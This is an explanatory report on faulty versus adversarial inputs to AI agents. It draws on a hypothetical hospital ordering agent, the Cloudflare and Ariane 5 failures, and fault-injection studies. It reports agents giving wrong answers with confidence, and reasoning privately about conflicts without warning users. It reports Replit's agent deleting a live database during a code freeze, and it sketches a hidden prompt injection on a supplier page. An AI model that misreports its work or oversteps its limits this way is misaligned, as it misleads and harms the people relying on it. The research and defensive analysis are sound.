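# Failure-Induced and Adversarial Inputs in AI Risk Analysis

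## What is the difference between an input caused by a fault and one chosen by an attacker?

AI systems act on information from other systems. A driving system uses camera and radar signals, and a credit model uses records from a bank's database. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over several steps, and it uses whatever those tools return. An upstream component is any sensor, database, service, tool or model whose output an AI system takes as input. When an upstream component supplies false information, the AI system can cause harm even while working as its developers intended.

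False input of this sort arises in two main ways. A failure-induced input is wrong because an upstream component failed, without anyone intending harm. An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make the AI system behave as they want. Engineers analyse failures with methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part of a system can fail and what the effects would be, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they identify commands that would be dangerous and work out how they could arise. For attackers they use threat modelling, which sets out who might attack, what they want, what they know and can do, and which routes they could use. The two sets of methods developed in different professions, and specialists still disagree about whether safety and security should be separate fields.

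### A hospital purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to keep one drug in stock. The agent reads the stock level from a database, reads suppliers' web pages for prices and availability, and places orders. It does all three through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. The wards use 20 units a day, delivery takes 7 days, and the agent orders when stock falls to 200 units. The wards use 140 units during those 7 days, so 60 units, or three days' supply, remain when the delivery arrives.

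Now suppose every row in the stock table appears twice. The database adds up the rows and returns double the true figure. When 200 units are left, the agent receives a figure of 400 and does nothing. It orders only when the reported figure reaches 200, which happens when 100 units are left. Those 100 units will last five days, but delivery takes seven, so the hospital has none of the drug for two days.

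More generally, if the reported stock is $k$ times the true stock, the agent orders when $200/k$ units are actually left, which last $10/k$ days. The drug runs out if $10/k$ is less than 7, so the hospital can absorb an overstatement of up to about 43 per cent. An attacker with access to the database could plant the same doubled figure and cause the same two-day shortage.

### Faults, errors and failures

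*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for tracing such a shortage to its cause. It defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, including stored information, that may lead to a failure. A fault is "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

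The three form a chain, and the chain runs on from one system to the next. If component B receives a service from component A, then a failure of A is an external fault for B. In the hospital it could go like this:

1. A script copies stock records into the database without checking whether a row is already there. This is a dormant fault, harmless as long as the script runs once.
2. One night the connection drops and the script starts again from the beginning. The fault becomes active, and the table now holds every row twice. That is an error, but so far the database has given nobody a wrong answer.
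3. The agent asks for the total and the database returns 400 for a true stock of 200. The database has now failed.
4. For the agent, the 400 is an external fault. It enters the text that the language model works from and becomes an error there.
5. The agent places no order, which is a failure of its service to the hospital.

Many errors disappear before they cause a failure, as when a clerk deletes the duplicate rows before the agent's next query. An external fault also usually needs a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables the external one to do harm. Here the vulnerability is that the agent accepts a sudden doubling of stock with no delivery to explain it.

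Their taxonomy also separates explicit faults, which come with a warning signal such as an error message or a timeout, from silent faults, which do not. A silent fault yields a well-formed, plausible but wrong value, such as the doubled stock figure.

In this scheme, the word "fault" also covers attacks: "a malicious external fault is an attack." Work on the scheme began in 1980 with a committee on fault-tolerant computing, but the classification did not include intentional malicious faults until a 1992 book, after dependability researchers had realised that nonmalicious faults were only part of their problem. Outside dependability research, it is clearer to use "fault" without an adjective only for the nonmalicious kind.

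A fault can be deliberate without being malicious. Avižienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious human-made faults into mistakes, which the person is unaware of making, and bad decisions, which are deliberate. An administrator who switches off the duplicate check to speed up the nightly import makes a deliberate choice that may leave the wards without a drug. The doubled figure that results is still failure-induced, because the administrator did not want the agent to order late.

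### One input, two origins

An intruder could insert the second copy of each row by hand. The agent would receive exactly the same 400 and do the same thing with it. An input's content therefore cannot show whether it came from a fault or an attacker, so the definitions have to depend on the process that produced it.

Security guidance has long recognised that the same failure can be accidental or deliberate. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a server that goes offline. The cause could be a denial-of-service attack, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe an attacker who warms a computer's memory chips with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past its software security. Heat also causes memory errors by accident.

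The difference between the processes can be put more exactly. Write $s$ for the true stock and $x$ for the figure that the agent receives. A faulty database returns

$$x = g(s, e),$$

where $e$ stands for whatever set the fault off, such as a dropped connection. Nothing in $g$ refers to the effect on the agent. The script would duplicate the rows if the hospital had no agent at all. An attacker instead picks $x$ from the set $A$ of figures that they are able to plant, and picks it for the sake of $a(x)$, the action that the agent takes on receiving $x$. If $U$ measures how much the attacker values each action, the ideal choice is

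$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in A} U(a(x)).$$

Attackers may know $a$ only roughly and settle for something that works. Still, an adversarial input depends on what the agent would do with it, and a failure-induced input does not. (An agent that floods a database with queries may help to break it, but the broken database still does not pick its wrong answer for the effect.)

In the hospital example, this matters if the attacker wants the shortage to last more than two days. Holding the reported figure at 400 would stop the agent from ordering at all. A fault can have the same effect, for instance if the database stops updating and returns the same old number every day. But that fault would occur only by chance, while an attacker can search for the figure that does the most damage.

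In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why cryptographic protocols of only two to five messages so often contain bugs that come to light years after publication. They attributed this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted "Satan's computer" with "Murphy's computer", the ordinary machine that suffers random errors and mistakes. He wrote that the adversary tries to make things "fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

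Some adversarial inputs have no obvious equivalent among inputs caused by faults. The supplier pages that the hospital's agent reads cross a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A dishonest supplier could hide a sentence on its page telling any AI reader to buy from that supplier at any price. This is prompt injection, the placing of instructions in content that a language model reads so that the model follows them. It is hard to think of a database fault that would produce such a sentence. Doubled, stale or missing figures could come from either a fault or an attacker, so an investigator has to look at access logs and the history of the rows. Even then, the cause may remain a hypothesis, which the definition of a fault by Avižienis and colleagues allows for.

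Recent papers on agents classify these inputs differently. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) separates nonmalicious faults, such as duplicate jobs, unit errors and tools that do nothing, from adversarial behaviour, such as fabricated reports of tool success. An agent may have trouble distinguishing a tool that silently did nothing from a forged message saying that it worked. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, classes timeouts, stale data and prompt injection together as "tool faults" and groups them by how visible they are to the agent. This is reasonable for testing the agent's immediate response, which can depend only on what reaches the agent, but it would be less useful for estimating how often each problem will occur.

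### Unfamiliar inputs, malicious users and the agent's own mistakes

Neither definition mentions whether the input is unusual. Machine learning researchers worry about inputs unlike a model's training data. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, describe one form of this problem, data drift, in which a model trained on one distribution of data encounters a different one in practice. Whether an input is familiar is a separate question from where it came from. A reported stock of 400 units is a familiar number, whether a script or an intruder put it there. A stock of minus 30 would be unfamiliar, and a bug could produce it. If an epidemic triples the use of the drug, the agent receives figures that are unfamiliar and correct. A filter that flags unusual values would catch the minus 30, raise a false alarm over the epidemic figures,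 and let the 400 through from either source.

Whether the system's own user is malicious is a separate question from whether an input is adversarial. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the harm that agents do by whether the operator is benign or malicious. Under that scheme, a prompt injection by an outsider counts as unintentional harm because the operator meant well, but it is still an adversarial input because the outsider chose it. If a hospital employee tells the agent to order extra opioids and then steals them, the operator is malicious, but the stock figures and supplier pages may all be accurate. If the employee also falsifies the stock records to justify the order, those records are an adversarial input planted by an insider.

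Some accidents don't begin with a bad input. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat the same action or interpret tool feedback inconsistently even when user inputs are benign, and attributes this to how the agents track their state. Replit's coding agent reportedly wiped a database that was in live use in July 2025, although it had repeated instructions to change nothing while a code freeze was in force.

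*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the Replit case among 487 public records of agent-related events. Kumar and colleagues found no adversary-supplied trigger in 92 of the records, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. Another 285 records came from responsible disclosures of vulnerabilities or from research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that these numbers reflect what people choose to publish and are not failure rates, and they disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The 92 records are good evidence that agents do damage without an attacker, but much weaker evidence about failure-induced inputs, because none of the registry's eight families of trigger is specifically for innocent upstream faults. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 92 began with bad data and how many with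 a bad decision by the agent.

There are also inputs that fit neither definition well, such as messages from another AI agent whose harmful aims no person chose.

### How earlier taxonomies divide the causes

NIST's guide, written for US federal agencies, sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers, and the guide's examples include suppliers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software. Environmental sources are disasters and outages outside the organisation's control. The hospital's duplicated rows would be accidental if an administrator ran the import twice, and structural if the software did so on its own.

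The guide then rates the types on different scales, each with five levels from very low to very high. An adversary gets three ratings:

- capability, meaning expertise and resources;
- intent, which runs from defacing or disrupting an organisation's computers to destroying one of its core functions;
- targeting, which runs from no particular target to persistent attention to one organisation and its most valuable assets.

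The other three types get a single rating, range of effects, which measures how much of the organisation's computing an event involves, from hardly any to nearly all of it. The difference makes sense, since a power cut has no intentions to rate. But range of effects suits floods and power cuts better than silent faults. The duplicated rows involve one table in one database, so they would rate low, or fall between levels if the hospital regards that table as critical. The guide assesses impact separately, and the harm to patients who miss their doses would have to be counted there.

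For machine learning in particular, an influential early list is that of Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint effort by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. It has 11 intentional failure modes, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and 6 unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That phrase fits the hospital agent well, as it followed its ordering rule to the letter. The six unintentional modes are these:

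| Unintentional failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained by reward exploits a gap between the stated reward and the intended one |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt to an environment unlike the one it was tested in |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that no attacker has altered |
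| Common corruption | The system cannot handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions |

None of the six unintentional modes is a fault in another component. Common corruption comes nearest, since a failing camera can produce a noisy image, but the entry covers only the model's inability to cope with noise. It would not cover the doubled stock figure, which contains no noise. Under incomplete testing, Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is a change in the world that a working camera would report correctly. Other components do appear among the 11 intentional modes, where attackers tamper with a model that others will download or exploit a bug in software the system depends on. The list therefore covers an attack through the hospital's software supplier, but not an ordinary bug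 from the same supplier.

Microsoft's later lists for agents do not clearly fill the gap. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) drops the division by intent and sorts failures by whether they damage security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of simulated attacks. Six are attacks, and the seventh is the leaking of internal details that help attackers. Simulated attacks would be expected to turn up attacks, so the additions provide little evidence of how common innocent faults are.

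Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories on failures in AI systems and on fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults into a test system to see how it responds. Starting from the 2004 definition of failure, they list data, development, deployment and network faults alongside external attacks. Their examples of data faults include text in the wrong encoding and an integer where the program expects a string. Mismatches like these often stop a program with an error message. The hospital's duplicated rows have the right encoding and type, so the program keeps running.

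## How do faults in other components become plausible inputs to an AI system?

The hospital's doubled stock figure came from a script that ran twice. A wrong figure could reach the same agent by many other routes, and on each of them the fault might be explicit or silent. For the hospital, the possibilities might look like this:

| Route | Explicit fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The scale under the drug shelf sends no reading | The scale has drifted and reads 10 per cent too high |
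| Data pipeline | The nightly import stops with an error | The import copies every row twice |
| Feature file, a list of the measurements a model uses | The model that forecasts demand cannot load the list | The list leaves out the season, so the model predicts no winter peak |
| Model-serving infrastructure | The language model's provider reports that the service is unavailable | A misconfigured server occasionally garbles a digit |
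| Retrieval, the lookup of documents for a model to read | The search index is offline | The search returns last year's price list |
| Tool | The ordering tool times out | The tool counts packs of ten where the agent expects single units |
| Another model | A model that summarises suppliers' notices returns a blank | The summary drops the word "not" |

Yu and colleagues list real counterparts to several of these, including outdated models, wrong file paths, changes to a service's API, and congested networks that delay or lose data. They also mention that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023, which would count as explicit faults.

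### Kinds of fault

The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues distinguishes content failures, in which a result arrives but is wrong or unusable, from timing failures, in which it comes late or never. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to agents' MCP calls and also sorted failures by persistence. A permanent failure recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause, a transient one soon passes without repair, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts.

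A fault's persistence can determine whether it does any harm. Suppose the hospital's agent checks the stock once a day. If the figure is doubled only on the day that stock reaches 200 units, the agent orders a day late, at 180, and 40 units are left when the delivery arrives. If the doubling is permanent, the hospital runs out. If the figure is doubled on a random half of days, the hospital runs out only if the doubling affects all four checks at 200, 180, 160 and 140 units, which has a probability of $(1/2)^4$, or about 6 per cent. Intermittent faults tend to come in bursts, so four bad days in a row would be more likely than that.

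A fault can also change type before it reaches the AI system. If the stock feed stops and the database keeps returning the last figure it received, the agent gets an old number on time, so a timing failure upstream becomes a content failure for the agent. A program that catches an error and fills in a zero turns an explicit fault into a silent one.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other organisations' websites and protects them from attack. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) called the outage of 18 November its worst since 2019. The outage started with the input to a machine learning model that gives every request a bot score. The score indicates whether a person or a program sent the request, and customers use it to decide which bots to let in. A feature file lists the traits of a request that the model takes into account,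 about 60 at the time. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network quickly because attackers change their methods often.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database, which stores its data in underlying tables spread over many machines and gives users a combined view of them. Before the change, a user who listed a table's columns saw only those of the combined view. Afterward, the list also included the columns of the underlying tables. The longer list was accurate, and the engineers intended it as part of a move to finer access control. But the query that built the feature file asked for columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the incomplete query was a dormant fault, and the new permissions activated it.

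The software that handled requests reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. The file must have had more than three times its usual number of entries, although Cloudflare describes the growth only as a doubling or more. The limit was meant to control memory use and did not check for duplicates, so a file that listed each of 60 features twice would have passed with 120 entries.

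Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that processes each request, to a new one. The new proxy's code did not handle the error that the oversized file caused, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Rules that block low scores also block zero, and Cloudflare said that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives. The same file caused an explicit failure for some customers and a silent one for others. The silent failure did less damage in this case. At 13:05, engineers reduced the impact of the outage by moving two of Cloudflare's own services back to the old proxy.

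Errors began at 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times), but engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. At first they suspected an attack. The new permissions were reaching the database machines gradually, so every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran, and the whole network repeatedly failed and recovered. Cloudflare called this very unusual for an internal error, whereas hostile traffic can easily come in waves. Once all the database machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

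Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. It runs entirely outside Cloudflare's infrastructure, so a fault in the network should not have affected it. Two unrelated breakdowns at the same time seem unlikely, while an attacker would have a reason to take down both. Staff were also worried about a recent series of large denial-of-service attacks. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) observed that the errors indicated failures in processing on the servers, not in network connections. A bad file could have caused such failures, but so could a flood of hostile requests.

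Engineers stopped producing new feature files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. All services were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare then resolved to harden how its systems take in its own configuration files "in the same way we would for user-generated input", which would in effect put a trust boundary inside its own network. Programmers usually check what users submit because it may be malformed or malicious. The feature file came from Cloudflare's own database, but a proxy needs protection from an oversized file whoever produced it.

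### Diagnostic data read as flight data

Even an error report can become a plausible input if the program that receives it treats it as ordinary data. This happened on 4 June 1996, on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The rocket's flight software was conventional, but it relied on upstream components much as an AI system does. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and an on-board computer used the active unit's data to steer.

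The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a number that became too large for the software in its inertial reference units to convert. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds of flight although it no longer served any purpose. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so one of the routine's results exceeded 32,767, the largest number that the software's 16-bit format could hold. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and had protected four. They left this one unprotected because they wrongly believed that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

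When the conversion failed, the active unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The standby unit could not take over because it had stopped for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

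The unit did report its own failure, but there was no working unit to switch to, and the computer kept steering by what the failed one sent. The hospital's agent could make a similar mistake if a supplier's tool put 503, a standard code for an unavailable service, in the price field.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" in the rocket's development. A second unit protects against random hardware failure, since both units are unlikely to break at once, but not against a design fault that they share. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

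### Faults in the servers that run a model

For an application built on a language model, the model is an upstream component, and the servers that run it can develop faults without going offline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's post-mortem of three bugs that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The first was a routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips, which corrupted output during text generation. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. It interfered with how the model selected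 the most likely next pieces of text and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users still received answers, and the decline at first looked like normal variation in performance. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log, dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and says users' detailed reports helped find the faults. It also states that Anthropic never deliberately lowers quality in response to demand, which a user cannot check from a poor answer alone.

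The routing error was intermittent across the service but more persistent for some users. By the company's count, about 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups as well, and the user could get degraded answers for much of a session.

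An agent's record of its own earlier work is also an input that can be damaged. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes a later round of complaints to three changes in its products, all resolved by 20 April 2026. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation of one of them. To speed up sessions idle for more than an hour, engineers had the software discard Claude's older reasoning when the user returned. Because of a bug, the software kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

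### How common each kind is among MCP tools

Single cases do not show how often each kind of fault occurs. Iannillo and colleagues wanted to test agents with faults in realistic proportions, so they looked for evidence in public bug reports on tools that agents reach through MCP. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 repositories of MCP tool software and took up to 200 recent issues and up to 200 recent proposed code changes from each. After removing duplicates, threads about build problems and non-English threads, they had 57,240 threads, which they used GPT-4o to classify by failure mode and persistence. Two researchers also independently labelled a sample of 117 threads. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that allows for chance agreement) of 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence.

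About three quarters of the threads, 42,411, did not describe a failure, and in another 261 the failure mode was uncertain. The rest divide as follows:

| Failure mode | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error (an error message in place of a result) | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 552 | 10,393 |
| Incorrect output (valid structure, wrong meaning) | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 50 | 1,939 |
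| Silent drop (no reply at all) | 963 | 167 | 4 | 83 | 1,217 |
| Invalid output (wrong type or structure) | 511 | 47 | 1 | 25 | 584 |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 24 | 233 |
| Minor mistake (valid structure, small deviation) | 177 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 202 |

Excluding the uncertain cases, 71 per cent of the failures were explicit errors and 10 per cent were timing failures. Iannillo and colleagues count the remaining 19 per cent as silent, but that includes invalid output, which a simple format check could catch. Incorrect output and minor mistakes, the two modes in which the result is well-formed but wrong, make up 15 per cent.

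By persistence, 91.3 per cent of the failures were permanent, 8.0 per cent intermittent and 0.75 per cent transient. These are shares of what people reported, and Iannillo and colleagues warn that they are not rates of failure in operation, because bug reports over-represent faults that persist and that others can reproduce. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. If each bad result has a probability $r$ of leading someone to file a report, a fault that causes $n$ bad results gets reported with probability

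$$1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

With $r$ at 1 per cent, a transient fault that spoils one call has a 1 per cent chance of being reported, while a permanent fault that spoils 300 calls has a 95 per cent chance. Even if the two kinds of fault were equally common, permanent faults would appear in the reports 95 times as often.

Iannillo and colleagues compare their distribution with an earlier study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4 per cent were "Bohrbugs", bugs that reappear reliably under the same conditions. That is also a majority, but much smaller than their 91.3 per cent. Spacecraft software is very different from MCP tools, so the gap is only weak evidence of how far reporting distorts the figures.

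Under the same model, bug reports probably also understate silent faults, because users cannot report a wrong value they do not notice. If they notice only one wrong value in ten, $r$ falls to 0.1 per cent, and a silent fault has to produce about 3,000 wrong results to have the same 95 per cent chance of being reported. Well-formed but wrong results therefore probably make up more than 15 per cent of MCP tool failures, but the threads are not enough to determine how much more.

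## What do AI agents do when a tool returns a faulty result?

A wrong stock figure harms the hospital only if the agent acts on it. The agent might instead query the database again, compare the figure with yesterday's, or ask a pharmacist. Researchers use fault injection to find out what agents actually do.

### How a fault-injection experiment works

To test the hospital's agent, an experimenter would put a small program between the agent and its tools. The experiment could go like this:

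1. In a clean run, the program passes every message on unchanged. The database returns 200 units and the agent places an order.
2. In a faulted run of the same task, the program intercepts the reply to the stock query and changes 200 to 400. Everything else works normally.
3. The experimenter compares the two runs. Did the agent question the 400? Did it do anything differently as a result? Did the hospital get its drug in time?

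The answers to these questions can differ. An agent might remark that 400 looks odd and still place no order. Language models generate text partly at random, so two clean runs of the same task may end differently. An experimenter who compares one faulted run with one clean run could mistake this variation for an effect of the fault.

### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, changed their plan and recovered. The 24 tasks took place in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading interface. Each faulted trial had one fault. Three kinds were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error of the sort that appears when someone has renamed one of a tool's parameters. The fourth was silent. The tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content,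 such as a number that was 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with one item missing. (The hospital's doubled figure is further off than any of these numbers.)

The six models were a reasoning version and an ordinary "instruct" version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Reasoning versions work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and dropped 226 in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool. Another language model then read a tool result and the agent's next message from each trial and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It did not know whether there had been a fault.

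| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

The rates for the three explicit faults were within a point of each other, even though they call for different responses.

Some of the agents that reported a problem after a silent fault would have reported one anyway. Suppose that agents make such unrelated complaints at the same rate with or without a fault, and that they really notice a share $d$ of the silent faults. Then

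$$d + (1 - d) \times 0.268 = 0.588,$$

which gives a $d$ of about 44 per cent. The same calculation for explicit faults gives 88 per cent. This is only a rough correction, because Kraishan took the correct results from the middle of each task and many of the silent faults came earlier.

Recovery was harder to measure. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model, but two clean runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. The match rate was 60.4 per cent after silent faults and about 59 per cent after timeouts and renamed parameters, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9 per cent.

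The figure for silent faults is less reassuring than it looks, because these faults changed what the agent read but not the environment. If a pharmacist asked the hospital's agent for the stock level, the agent could wrongly answer "400" and still leave every record correct.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a larger gap using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Faults were either explicit or silent, and affected either one call or every call to the tool. Even with a prompt that warned about tool failures and explained how to respond, agents recovered from 81 per cent of the explicit faults that affected one call, but only 28 per cent of the silent ones, although calling the tool again would have fixed either kind. When the fault affected every call, agents recovered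 from 38 per cent of explicit faults and 18 per cent of silent ones.

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks when the tools worked, 49 per cent when one call returned an explicit error, and 6 per cent when one call returned a silent error. With the warning, it completed 28 per cent of tasks in the silent-error case. *AgentCheck* found a similar pattern. Agents passed about nine in ten tests with broken tool calls and about half of the tests with bad data.

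Kraishan also prompted two of the models to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but this made no detectable difference. Zhu and colleagues' prompt gave more detail about what could go wrong and what to do about it, which may be why it helped.

### Confident answers from incomplete data

An agent that fails to get the data it needs can report the failure or present a wrong answer as fact. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often each happens. They gave agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task had a known answer that the agent could also reach by a route that avoided the fault.

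Over 2,100 faulted runs, the share of correct answers ranged from 19 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 68 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. Between 6 and 26 per cent of runs, depending on the model, ended in what Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication, a confident answer that was wrong or had no support. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault made even more difference than the model:

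| Fault | Fabricated | Reported failure or gave no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one partial-data case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, such as when the result had only one row.

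One might expect agents to fabricate after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite. When a call kept failing visibly, agents that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7 per cent of runs, against 21 per cent for those that repeated it once or not at all. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents rarely repeated it: in 554 of 609 runs they did so at most once, and 28 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". The agent accepts the bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. (Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, so the agent also had to look elsewhere.)

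To check that the content of the tool's reply caused the fabrication, the researchers varied only that content and kept the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35 per cent of runs after partial data, 20 per cent after an empty result and 16 per cent after a message that the data was unavailable. For the smallest Llama model, the rates after partial data and after the message were close, at 37 and 33 per cent.

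They then added a monitor. After an error appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched the agent and could advise it. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated sums and averages. If the check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent.

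The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38 to 32 per cent. It acted only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. A sum over half the rows would also pass the recalculation, since it is the right sum for the rows the agent received. The hospital's 400 would pass too, because it appears in the database's reply. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but not for partial data, where a figure like the $32,000 is not invented from the agent's side.

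### Noticing a problem without reporting it

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about reasoning. In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally well. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17 to 26 per cent.

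Kraishan compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with itself. Kraishan also counted an agent as having noticed a fault only if it reported it. A reasoning model that detected a fault privately and then tried another tool without reporting it would count as not having noticed. This might explain part of the result, including why reasoning models changed course more often.

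Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found direct evidence that agents can notice a problem without telling the user. They tested 14 models by altering the results of web searches, calculations and summaries written by a second model. Agents put plausible false search results into their final answers 68 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for calculations. Two Qwen3 models adopted bad results less often when they reasoned first. But when they reasoned and still gave a corrupted calculation as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and the correct value in more than 60 per cent. Across searches and calculations, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that contained false results warned the user.

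Six models adopted corrupted calculations 40 per cent of the time when a tool returned them, but 2 per cent of the time when the user supplied the same output. The models had different tools available in the two conditions, so trust in the source may not fully explain the difference.

An external warning may not be enough either. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents to count the catalogue records that met certain conditions, while the catalogue silently ignored part of the request. Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74 per cent of runs with this fault. When an automatic check warned the agent that a count had failed, 70 per cent of runs still ended in a wrong answer. Adding permission to say that the count "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18 per cent. These agents apparently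 tended to give a number unless told they could decline.

### Larger models and different agent software

Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in the proportions they had found in bug reports on MCP tools. They used 25 tasks, two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three software frameworks for running agents. Each combination ran three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: with no injection program, with a program that changed nothing, and with faults. A language model scored each result out of 10, and the average score for task completion fell by 60 per cent under faults, from 8.08 to 3.23.

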